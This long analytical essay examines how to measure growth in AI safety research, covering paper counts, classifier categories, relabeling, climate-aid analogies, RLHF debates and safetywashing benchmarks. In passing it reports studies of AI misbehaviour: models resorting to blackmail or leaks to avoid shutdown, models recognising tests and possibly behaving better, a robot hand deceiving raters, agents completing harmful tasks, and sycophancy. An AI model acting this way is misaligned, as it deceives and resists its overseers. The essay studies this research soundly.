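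Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the papers from the ten conferences. Silva and Oduro found few papers on the subjects that an outsider might expect to dominate: 2 on control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to defeat its overseers; 14 on scheming, in which a model hides its aims; 11 that test models for dangerous abilities; and 1 on biological risk. They conclude that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

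The same four subjects make up 4.3% of the tracker's papers, more than three times their share in Silva and Oduro's count. Part of the gap comes from the different years the two counts cover. Of the tracker's 2,328 papers, 999 are from 2026, which Silva and Oduro left out. The tracker's makers also say that tests of dangerous abilities and research on scheming started from almost nothing.

The rest may come largely from the choice of categories. Silva and Oduro use 19 subjects and the tracker uses 17. The two extra subjects, harm evaluations and audits, together contain 104 papers. If a paper tests whether a model will help with fraud, Silva and Oduro's model can label it a harm evaluation, but the tracker's model may have to label it a dangerous-capability evaluation or something that fits even less well. Moving about two-thirds of those 104 papers to dangerous-capability evaluations would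 close the gap.

Red-teaming and adversarial robustness are another example. The two counts differ widely on each category, but the categories together make up 25% of the papers in both counts. The models appear to have found a similar amount of research on attacks and defenses but divided it differently between the two categories.

Small categories are especially sensitive to such choices. Each paper appears in the table only once, under its main subject. If researchers trick a model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, their paper may count as red-teaming and not as biorisk, so the single biorisk paper doesn't mean that only one paper in six years dealt with biological weapons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which corrected a language model's categories by hand, also found that the best category may be unclear when a paper touches on several areas. Mistakes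 can also distort small counts. If Silva and Oduro's model misfiled one in a hundred of the other papers, and all of these belonged to the four rare subjects, those subjects would really have about 50 papers instead of 28.

Conference papers are also a poor sample of this kind of research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes a continuing shift toward control, a subject with 2 papers in one frontier count and 9 in the other. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 papers that test whether models can act on their own and 6 that test for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. Those 19 papers come from roughly one year, while Silva and Oduro found 11 dangerous-capability evaluations in six years.

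Some of the missing work probably appeared in the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which Silva and Oduro exclude. The tracker seems to omit most of it too. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, the two projects report the same total number of papers for the three conferences they both cover. Companies publish other work directly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on 323 documented events, mentions a June 2025 Anthropic study in which 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks in stress tests to avoid being shut down.

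### Why 1.3% is not the share relevant to catastrophe

Silva and Oduro are too narrow in describing the 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk, because research classed under other subjects might also help with that risk. For example, interpretability researchers can build probes, small programs that check a model's inner workings for signs of a particular thought or aim. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists detecting hidden goals among the intended uses. If this works, a paper on probes could help with scheming as much as a paper with "scheming" in its title.

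Companies have already used interpretability in safety checks. *A genealogy of AI safety* recounts how Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release using a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The method indicated that the model recognized it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. This matters for any test of dangerous behavior because a model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual. A paper presenting such a method would count as interpretability and wouldn't appear among the 28.

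Scalable oversight is an even clearer omission, because it is close to the original concern about highly capable AI. Silva and Oduro found 113 papers on it, four times as many as on control, scheming, dangerous abilities and biorisk combined.

It would also be wrong to count every interpretability paper as work on catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro's rules include studies of toy models that offer a general insight into how models represent things or reason. Some of these studies will matter for powerful systems and some won't, and it is hard to tell which from the abstracts. In 37% of the safety abstracts, the researchers name no harm. In the rest, the most common words for harm include "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", which could describe either a chatbot that writes insults or one that helps a terrorist.

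A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database of nearly 4,000 papers, would rather divide alignment research by purpose. Some researchers try to work out how to align an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence. Others align only current systems and hope the results will be a useful tool for the harder problem. Both could publish papers on interpretability or alignment training, so a table of subjects can't separate the two groups.

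The breakdown also bears on the complaint that frontier safety is too narrow. Harm and trustworthiness evaluations are the only safety subject whose description includes biased and unfair output, but none of the 91 papers on it gives race more than a passing mention. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because their rules classify most research on social bias as ethics. Still, only 11% of all their safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in even one sentence, so researchers in this literature seldom say who would get hurt. The other 89% may still discuss danger, because Silva and Oduro did not count general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk.

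### How the mixture changed

Silva and Oduro report that safety research moved from understanding models toward attacking and constraining them. They give the changes as shares of each year's safety papers. In 2020, for example, interpretability and related work made up 55.9% of 34 papers, or about 19.

| Group of subjects | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9%, about 19 papers | 32.5%, about 417 papers | About 22-fold |
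| Attacks, defenses, alignment training and evaluations | 18%, about 6 papers | 60%, about 769 papers | About 128-fold |
| Agent foundations | 17.6%, about 6 papers | 0.6%, about 8 papers | Little change |
| Oversight, policy and the rest | About 3 papers | About 88 papers | About 29-fold |
| All frontier safety papers | 34 papers | 1,282 papers | 38-fold |

Interpretability's share fell by more than 20 percentage points, but the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold. They account for roughly a third of the total increase of 1,248 papers, while attacks, defenses, alignment training and evaluations account for about 61%. Silva and Oduro connect the rise of attacks, training and safeguards with the spread of chat models, which seems right, since few people had access to a chatbot they could try to jailbreak in 2020.

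Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how an idealized agent would reason and pursue goals. MIRI worked on it long before language models became popular. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but this is true only of its share. They found 37 such papers in six years, with 6 in 2020, 8 in 2025, and about 6 a year in between. It was always a tiny subject at these conferences and stayed about the same size while the subjects around it grew. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes a loss of support outside the conferences, including MIRI's decision in 2024 to turn from technical research to communications and policy. It also warns that the name "agent foundations" is newer than the work, so a keyword search finds almost nothing from before 2024.

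These multiples are as fragile as the tracker's hundredfold rise because they start from only 34 papers in 2020. If the 2020 count missed 6 papers on attacks and defenses, the growth in that group would be about 64-fold instead of 128-fold. Silva and Oduro warn that even the shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers.

In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, more than half of the papers from 2020 were about interpretability and understanding, and adversarial robustness was only part of a group of about 6 papers. Silva and Oduro searched more conferences, but this doesn't easily explain such a large difference, because more than half of the 2020 papers in their data came from the tracker's three conferences.

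A more likely explanation is that the two projects treat narrow systems differently. In 2020, researchers mostly studied adversarial attacks on image-recognition programs, as in the bicycle example, and Silva and Oduro would class that work as reliability. The tracker found only 105 safety papers in those three years, so if its model was a little more lenient, a few dozen image papers would have been enough to make adversarial robustness its leading subject. So two projects with nearly the same classes can disagree about what early safety researchers mostly did.

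The disagreement affects the story one can tell. According to one count, interpretability gave way to attacks and defenses, and according to the other, it first had to overtake them. Preprints offer some further evidence. *A genealogy of AI safety* uses keyword searches to estimate how many papers appeared each year on a large preprint site. These are the results for 2021 and 2025:

| Search | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
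|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 69 | 657 | About 10-fold |
| RLHF and related training methods | 25 | 1,777 | About 71-fold |
| All safety papers, each counted once | 351 | 3,813 | About 11-fold |

Here interpretability kept pace with the field, while preference training grew far faster. That agrees with the large rise in alignment training at the conferences but gives less support to the idea that interpretability lost much ground. The results depend on the search terms. The history's first search for interpretability returned papers from all over machine learning, so the final version uses narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability". The search for preference training includes "DPO" (direct preference optimization), a method introduced only in 2023. As with agent foundations, a search for newer names misses older work.

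The history also describes RLHF as moving out of the safety field and into ordinary practice. The 1,777 preprints from 2025 are more than four times the 398 alignment training papers that Silva and Oduro found in six years. The collections differ too much for an exact comparison, since most preprints never appear at one of the ten conferences. But the frontier count may well leave out much of the research now called "alignment", because the classifier classifies it as general machine learning. If so, the newer meaning of "alignment" inflates keyword counts more than frontier counts.

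Both frontier counts contain far more papers on attacking, training and guarding language models than they did in 2020, but this change doesn't show where those papers came from. A jailbreak paper from 2025 adds one paper to red-teaming whether it comes from a student who entered the field because of catastrophic risk, a security researcher who used to break into other software, or a computer vision team that switched from altered pictures to altered prompts and would have done so whatever the work was called.

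## How can renaming be told apart from new work?

The number of papers labeled as safety research can grow much faster or more slowly than research on catastrophic risk. The relationship between the two depends on what share of the labeled papers address catastrophic risk, and what share of all papers on catastrophic risk have the label.

### From labeled papers to relevant ones

Let L be the number of papers labeled "safety" in some year, and let T be the number that truly address catastrophic risk, whatever their authors call them. Let p be the share of L that truly addresses the risk, and r the share of T that carries the label. Papers that are both labeled and relevant make up L × p, and they also make up T × r. The two products are therefore equal, which gives

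T = L × p / r

In an invented example, 100 papers carry the label in the first year, and half of them address catastrophic risk (p = 0.5). Those 50 are only half of all papers on catastrophic risk (r = 0.5), so there are 100 such papers in total. Some years later, 3,800 papers carry the label, a 38-fold rise like the one at the ten conferences. But p has fallen to 0.1, so only 380 of them address catastrophic risk, and r has risen to 0.8, so the total number of papers on catastrophic risk is 475, or 4.75 times the number in the first year.

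Once "safety" covers toxicity filters and "alignment" covers instruction tuning, more papers with little bearing on catastrophe carry these labels, which lowers the share of labelled papers that do bear on it. A team that studies bicycles also lowers that share if it adds a sentence about safe deployment to its usual abstract.

Relabeling relevant work raises r. Suppose a researcher studies how learning systems earn rewards without doing the intended task, and used to call this reinforcement learning but now calls it AI safety. L goes up by one, but T doesn't change because the work was already relevant. A count can therefore exaggerate growth even if every paper in it is about catastrophic risk.

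The shares need not change as they did in the example. If teams doing relevant work start to call it "security" instead, r falls. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while p stayed at 0.5, the same 38-fold rise in labeled papers would mean a 76-fold rise in relevant ones. If both shares stay constant, L and T grow at the same rate, so even an inaccurate count gives the right growth rate.

The formula also works for papers picked out by a classifier, with the classifier's decision as the label. Growth estimates then depend on whether the classifier's errors change over time. ETO's published error rates don't show whether they do, because they are single figures for all years and measure errors against ETO's broad definition rather than one based on catastrophic risk.

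Even if we knew T exactly, we could not tell how much of the work exists because people are worried about AI, since some authors would have written relevant papers anyway.

### One definition for every year

The most obvious test is to apply one written definition to all the years. Silva and Oduro used this method, as did the tracker of three large conferences. The steep growth remained in both cases, so a change of definition between years can't explain it.

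But a model that classifies papers from only their titles and abstracts depends on how authors describe their work. Like the bicycle team, authors can rewrite their abstracts around safety without changing their research, and a fixed definition doesn't correct for that. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their figures describe "what each field chooses to put forward", and they plan to reclassify a sample using the full texts. ETO's classifier has the same weakness.

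Detecting this would require checking the classifier separately for each year. Silva and Oduro compared their main model with a second one on 400 papers for the first stage and 454 for the second, but they don't break down the agreement by year. The second sample included 100 safety papers drawn almost entirely at random. Only about one in twenty of the possible safety papers came from 2020, so probably about five of those 100 did. That is too few to show whether the model recognized safety research from 2020 as well as research from 2025.

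### Taking the words away

A more direct test is to blank out "safety", "alignment" and similar terms in every abstract and run the classifier again, or to run it on only the methods section. If, for example, 5% of the safety papers from 2020 but 40% of those from 2025 were no longer counted, much of the growth would depend on vocabulary.

The missing 40% would not necessarily be relabeled work, because some real safety papers are hard to recognize without the words. The researcher would also have to hide the words in papers that experts had already judged relevant and count how many of those the classifier dropped. The tracker's makers have published their prompts and data, so the test should not take much work, but nobody appears to have published one.

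Silva and Oduro come closest to telling renaming apart from new work, because they recorded vocabulary separately from subject. Their rules classify most research on racial bias as ethics, so they also had the model record whether each abstract describes the harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. Only 3 of 254 papers on race described racial harm in safety terms.

The same method could detect relabeling. Good evidence would be more and more papers on the robustness of image recognition using the language of safety while their experiments stayed the same. But the researchers recorded vocabulary only for papers already classified as safety or ethics in the first stage, which excluded robustness papers on narrow systems.

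A paper's references can also help tell renaming from new work, because they show which earlier work it builds on even if the author rewords the abstract. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* combined keywords with citations to find research on trustworthy AI. Its analysts looked for clusters of related papers in which many used the keywords. This let them find papers in those clusters that used none of the keywords. They also found that papers using "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were spread widely across AI research, so these words don't pick out a single subject.

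CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* used clusters of related papers to study how safety research had grown. One could look for renaming by comparing a cluster's overall growth with the growth in the number of its papers that mention safety. If a cluster on altered images doubled in size while the number of its papers that mention safety rose twentyfold, most of that rise would come from wider use of the word rather than growth in the research.

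However, CSET's current clusters depend partly on vocabulary. According to ETO, the program that builds them uses both citation links and text similarity, and the resulting map shows research at a single point in time. A stricter test would use only reference lists and build separate clusters for each year. Renaming could still affect the results, because authors who adopt the word "safety" may add a few references to the safety literature in their introductions.

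Citations are also better evidence of where research comes from than of what it is for. Jha and colleagues defended sorting the meanings of "alignment" without keyword or citation data by arguing that such data can reveal insular research communities but can't show whether those communities' aims conflict. Similarly, citations might show that jailbreak research descends from research on altered pictures, but they would not show whether it helps prevent a catastrophe.

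Nobody seems to have run this test yet either. The tracker's makers list citation networks as future work. *What holds AI safety together?* uses 200 safety papers to study who writes papers with whom, and a commenter on it called citation analysis a natural complement.

### Following the authors

Another test is to compare researchers' papers from before and after they first used "AI safety" in an abstract. Researchers who keep the same data sets, methods and measures of success have probably relabeled their work. Those who stop working on image recognition and start testing whether agents resist being switched off have taken up a new problem.

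The comparison needs a control group of colleagues who never used the word, because many computer vision researchers moved to language models after 2022 whether or not they cared about safety. If the control group made the same move at the same time, the general popularity of language models would explain the move better than concern about catastrophe.

The records needed to tell renaming from new work exist. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* took some of its data on authors and conferences from DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (2022) presents a method for following machine-learning researchers from topic to topic. It reports that people in image recognition rarely moved to completely unrelated areas, that some other researchers followed whatever was popular, and that many researchers changed their focus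 early in their careers. These are impressions from individual cases, and the paper leaves it to later work to measure how common the patterns are.

If the impression about image recognition is right, a vision researcher who appears in AI safety is probably doing work close to what they did before. They could have relabeled their old work or applied familiar skills to a new danger, and only reading the papers could show which.

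Newcomers are a bigger difficulty. A student whose first paper is about jailbreaks has no earlier work to compare it with, and newcomers may write a large share of the papers in a field growing this fast. The supervisor's earlier papers would be a partial substitute. Nobody appears to have compared authors' AI safety papers with their earlier work in this way.

Comparing the first and final versions of a paper can also reveal renaming. The tracker's makers couldn't retrieve the full text of 45 safety papers accepted by ICML in 2026 because the titles had changed significantly between the two versions. If the experiments are the same in both, adding or removing "safety" changes only the wording. Comparing first and final abstracts across whole conferences would show whether authors add the word more often than they remove it, but it would miss authors who chose the word from the start.

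### Measuring a change of meaning

Linguists can also measure drift from the text itself. In *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field*, Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020) did this with 37,464 AI-related articles from 2007 to 2016. For each year, they trained a program to represent every word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighboring words got similar numbers. They then chose two words whose meanings seemed stable and measured which of them a third word was closer to.

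To apply this to "alignment", one might choose "translation" and "preference":

position of "alignment" = log (similarity to "translation" / similarity to "preference")

Suppose the similarities were 0.6 and 0.3 in 2016. The position would be log 2, or about 0.7. If the two similarities had swapped by 2025, the position would be about −0.7, which would mean that researchers now use "alignment" more like "preference". A line fitted through the yearly positions gives the direction and speed of the change.

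Zhu and colleagues found that the meaning of "deep" moved away from "rigorous" and toward "neural", with a clear step in 2012, when a neural network greatly improved on earlier programs for recognizing images. Ten years of articles are therefore enough to detect such a shift. Unlike a keyword count, the method could show when "alignment" changed its meaning and by how much.

This method can't show how many papers are about catastrophic risk, because it gives each word a single position per year, however the word is used. If papers on machine translation became rarer, "alignment" would move away from "translation" even if every remaining author used it as before. The two comparison words may drift as well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causes, such as whether authors chose stronger words or the words had become weaker.

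Nobody appears to have published such a measurement of "alignment" or "safety" in research papers for the years of rapid growth. The closest is a study of OpenAI's vocabulary by Wilfley and colleagues, which covers only that company. Mentions of safety in OpenAI's web articles rose steeply between 2023 and 2024, but the number of news articles the company tagged "Safety" fell from 13 to 10, so more use of a word doesn't have to mean more items on the subject.

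### Who is behind the papers?

Authors can reword an abstract more easily than they can change employers or funders. The tracker's makers therefore searched the full texts of its safety papers for a list of organizations, training programs and funders connected with AI safety. They looked at the affiliations on the first page and at the acknowledgments, and used a language model to check that each match was more than a passing mention.

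Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers with a tracked organization or funder behind them grew from 5 to 150, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804. The share with such a connection fell from 5 of 9 to about 16%. Nine papers are a weak baseline, but the share was also higher across all the years before 2026 combined, at about 450 of 1,350 papers, or a third.

The 16% is a lower bound. The search missed organizations that weren't on the list and credits deep in an appendix. The makers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the figure only to about 17%. Gaps in the list could matter more, especially if it omits many recently founded groups, because those omissions would lower the share in 2026 but not in 2019.

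Most of the growth at these conferences therefore seems to come from people outside the organizations that the makers associate with safety. We would expect this if many researchers had relabeled their work, but also if concern about AI had spread to ordinary university departments. If a security researcher with a government grant finds a way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the finding matters just as much as if a safety funder had supported it.

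A connection doesn't guarantee relevance either. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, and all three companies also train commercial chatbots. An affiliation is a kind of label, with its own p and r, though researchers can't change it as quickly as they can change a word.

Counting people instead of papers avoids relying on how papers are worded. One estimate from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. The same person had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff for 2022. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years, while frontier safety papers at the ten conferences increased eightfold in the two years to 2025.

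The difference is suggestive, but it depends on whom the estimate includes. Its compiler searched for organizations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, found 70 technical organizations and 45 others, and estimated their staff from their websites. An academic who works on technical safety objected that this counts people at AI safety organizations, while many people elsewhere do such work without using the name. If most of the new papers come from universities, the number of papers could easily grow faster than this staff count without any relabeling.

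The estimate also has mistakes in the other direction. An employee of one research center thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. The technical list includes one organization twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also gives only one staff figure for each organization, so the compiler's growth curve of 21% a year probably misses much of the hiring at existing organizations. Part of the doubling since 2022 may come from a more thorough search.

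### What researchers learned from climate aid

Researchers have already measured both shares in foreign aid. In 1998, a committee of donor countries at the OECD introduced "Rio markers", which donors attach to projects that serve certain environmental goals. Donors decide for themselves when to use the marker for climate change, just as authors choose how to describe their own papers. Donors also have a reason to use it generously, since voters may like to see more spending on the climate.

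*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010) compared 21 donors' climate-change markers with the descriptions of 636,962 projects from 1995 to 2008. Donors had marked 10,414 projects as relevant to climate change, including tobacco control, a Belgian festival of love movies and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The researchers first searched all the descriptions, marked or not, for a wide range of keywords. This produced more than 30,000 possible projects on mitigation, which means reducing greenhouse gases, and more than 50,000 on adaptation, which means coping with a changing climate. They then assessed these by hand and discarded most of them. Finally, they went back to 8,854 projects that donors had marked but that were not on their own list. In the terms used above, they found:

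| Definition of relevance | Marked projects (L) | Marked and relevant | All relevant projects (T) | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation only | 10,414 | 2,798 | 6,052 | 27% | 46% |
| Any climate relevance, including adaptation | 10,414 | 4,321 | 16,559 | 41% | 26% |

The donors' total was 72% too high under the narrow definition, which was the official one. Under the wider definition it was 37% too low, even though most of the marked projects still didn't clearly qualify. To show that a total is too high, one therefore has to look for relevant work without the label as well as absurd examples under it. The figures are uncertain because another 2,867 marked projects had descriptions too thin to judge. If all of them were relevant, p under the wider definition would be 69%.

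Michaelowa and Michaelowa then asked whether the errors were random. They compared donors' marking with factors including voters' concern about the environment, press coverage of climate change and governments' political leanings. They report that political factors systematically influenced the marking, as did misunderstanding and carelessness. A similar study of AI could test whether the word "safety" appears more often in papers with little connection to it after a large funder invites proposals on the subject.

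Their table combines 14 years, so it can't separate real growth from relabeling over time. The Center for Global Development's *Coming Out in the Greenwash* (2020) reports that the share of direct government aid marked for climate mitigation rose from 7.8% in 2010 to 13.2%. Over the same period, the share spent on clearly relevant activities, such as solar and wind power, stayed flat or fell, as did the share for projects whose descriptions contained words such as "climate" or "renewable".

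Most of the rise came from donors marking a larger share of their spending on the same kinds of activity. In an average category, that share went from 9% in 2006 to 28% in 2016. Researchers could use the same method for AI papers by holding the topic fixed. Suppose robustness makes up 5% of a conference's papers in both 2019 and 2025, but the share of those papers that mention safety rises from 10% to 40%. Use of the label has then spread, even though robustness is no larger a part of the conference.

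The marking of some projects changed partway through. Japan financed a railway in Bangkok and described it throughout as a way to relieve traffic congestion. Almost none of the spending from 2010 to 2012 was marked as climate spending, but all of it was from 2016 to 2018. Funding did increase, but the new marking made the increase in climate spending look about twice as large.

A sudden change of label can accompany a real change in the work. The British government marked none of its contributions to CDC, its investment company for poor countries, as climate-related before 2015, and all of them by 2018. CDC had also begun to invest more in solar and wind power and had promised to consider climate change in every investment. The Center for Global Development thinks the marking probably understated the earlier climate work and overstated the later. The same could easily happen with a robustness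 team that starts to think seriously about catastrophe and rewrites its abstracts at the same time.

A modest version of the climate aid study for AI safety would cover two years, such as 2020 and 2025. Readers would judge full papers, with the date and the words "safety" and "alignment" hidden where possible. To estimate p, they would read a few hundred labeled papers. Estimating r is harder because relevant papers without the label are rare. If there were 50 among the roughly 6,900 unlabeled papers from 2020, a random sample of 500 would contain only about four. The readers would have to start with a wide search for older terms, such as "reward hacking", and for papers that cite early work on the risk, then discard most of the results. They would also need a strict and a generous definition of relevance, since people disagree about which research bears on catastrophe. Nobody appears to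 have published such a study.

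## Does work under the wider labels reduce catastrophic risk?

Work meant only to improve a chatbot's answers may still make later, more powerful systems safer. If most of the papers counted only under the wider meanings of "alignment" and "safety" help in this way, those meanings do little harm. Researchers have argued for years about whether such work helps, and the answer depends on the kind of work.

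### Did somebody have to build RLHF first?

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on RLHF, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it toward the actions they approve of. He expected simple versions of this to have problems because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because an AI might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

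Christiano wanted to work on those problems. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more ordinary reasons, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. A working version of RLHF would answer that objection. Some proposals for supervising more capable systems also use components of RLHF. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which won. A working system also lets researchers observe failures they could otherwise only predict, such as a model that learns to mislead its raters.

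Critics within the safety community answer that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, one of them argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and so had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that RLHF was only a modest improvement on instruction tuning. In his view, ChatGPT caused a stir because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

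Both figures are guesses, and they depend on how soon someone else would have done the same work. Christiano thinks someone would have built RLHF eventually. If so, its developers deserve less blame for the race and less credit for the later methods it made possible. Building it earlier gave them time to study its faults before AI became much more powerful.

Even if Christiano is right, his argument defends only the people who first made RLHF work, not everyone who has since refined it. He says that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and he wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure. For example, they might train a model to answer correctly where people can't check it, or find cases in which a model has information that it leaves out of its answers to users. A paper on making a chatbot's emails more pleasant does neither. Nearly all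 of the RLHF preprints in the keyword search described earlier came after the early work he defends.

### What preference training leaves unsolved

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better RLHF could solve from "fundamental" ones that would require a different method. Careless rating belongs to the first group, since a company can pay for more time and better instructions. A rater's limited view also belongs to the first group. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it when it appeared to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping in the images.

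A fundamental problem is that people can't judge work that is too hard for them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Raters can also be fooled. Because RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, a model can get a high score by sounding confident when it is wrong or by agreeing with the rater. Both problems should get worse as models become more capable than the people who rate them, which is when catastrophic risk would be highest.

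Christiano had expected such difficulties, so the list doesn't refute his case for building RLHF, but it is a reason not to treat a model as safe just because it was trained with RLHF. Casper and colleagues ask researchers to examine how RLHF's role as an engineering tool relates to its role as an alignment strategy, a distinction that the word "aligned" now obscures.

More recent tests of AI agents suggest that serious failures remain after the training. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks. In several of them, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. The Codex researchers would call this misalignment rather than incompetence. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behavior by only 5–10%.

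Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four sets of agent tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes when told to do it. Mistral-Large met about three-quarters of the scoring criteria and GPT-4o-mini about 70%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Mistral-Large, met only 11%. That may reflect less ability rather than better behavior, because the score doesn't distinguish refusing from trying and failing.

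The same team also placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that scored higher on two standard knowledge exams tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), though they were better at ordinary retail tasks (+0.60). The sample is small, and the models are older than today's leading ones. The team also didn't compare a model with and without preference training, so we can't tell from the results how much the training helped. They do show that widely used models could complete the standard training and still carry out most of a harmful request.

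### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Researchers often judge a safety method by a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model can get a better safety score just by being more capable, a company can build a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. This practice is known as safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which benchmarks allow it.

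They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and the same spread. They then calculated a weighted sum:

capabilities score = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

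Principal component analysis, a standard technique, set the weights so that the sum separated the models as widely as possible. The sum captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores and ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These are some of the results:

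| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
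| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which were used to measure "alignment" with human preferences, gave results much like those of ordinary capability tests. On MT-Bench, some of the best models without chat training scored higher than many models with it. More capable models knew more about what is ethical, but they also tended to flatter users more.

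A small change in how calibration is scored can greatly change how closely it correlates with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of (1 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, but only a 20.1% correlation when they measured calibration error alone. By calibration error, the chat models were less well calibrated than models without chat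 training.

They also give an example of safetywashing in practice. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, includes a version in which the text clearly states the answer. This version was included only for comparison with the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety. Scores on this version had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous version.

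### What a high correlation doesn't prove

A benchmark can correlate highly with capabilities and still be relevant to safety. More capable models are often newer, and may also have had more safety training. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, made this objection and added that choosing different models could lower a correlation. A member of the study's team agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection, but called them a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist as models grow.

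A property can also improve with capability and remain far from good enough. If larger models give false medical advice in 5% of cases instead of 20%, accuracy may correlate almost perfectly with capability, but the remaining errors could kill people. Ren and colleagues would leave such problems to capabilities researchers, arguing that these will shrink anyway. That is reasonable if the problems shrink in time, but they may still be common when the first model that could cause a catastrophe arrives.

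How researchers use a benchmark also matters. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was designed for studying how people could get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. An experimenter can keep the model the same and compare how often people reach the right answer with and without a new method of supervision. Scores across different models don't show whether the method helps. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such careful uses once a benchmark becomes popular, because later work on image recognition tests dropped similar safeguards. Their doubt is a good reason to distrust a company that boasts of its GPQA score, but it doesn't make research on supervision worthless.

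The study is from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it in full on the newest models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks (48 in the main analysis). They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to tests of capability than to other tests of the same safety concept. The overall pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

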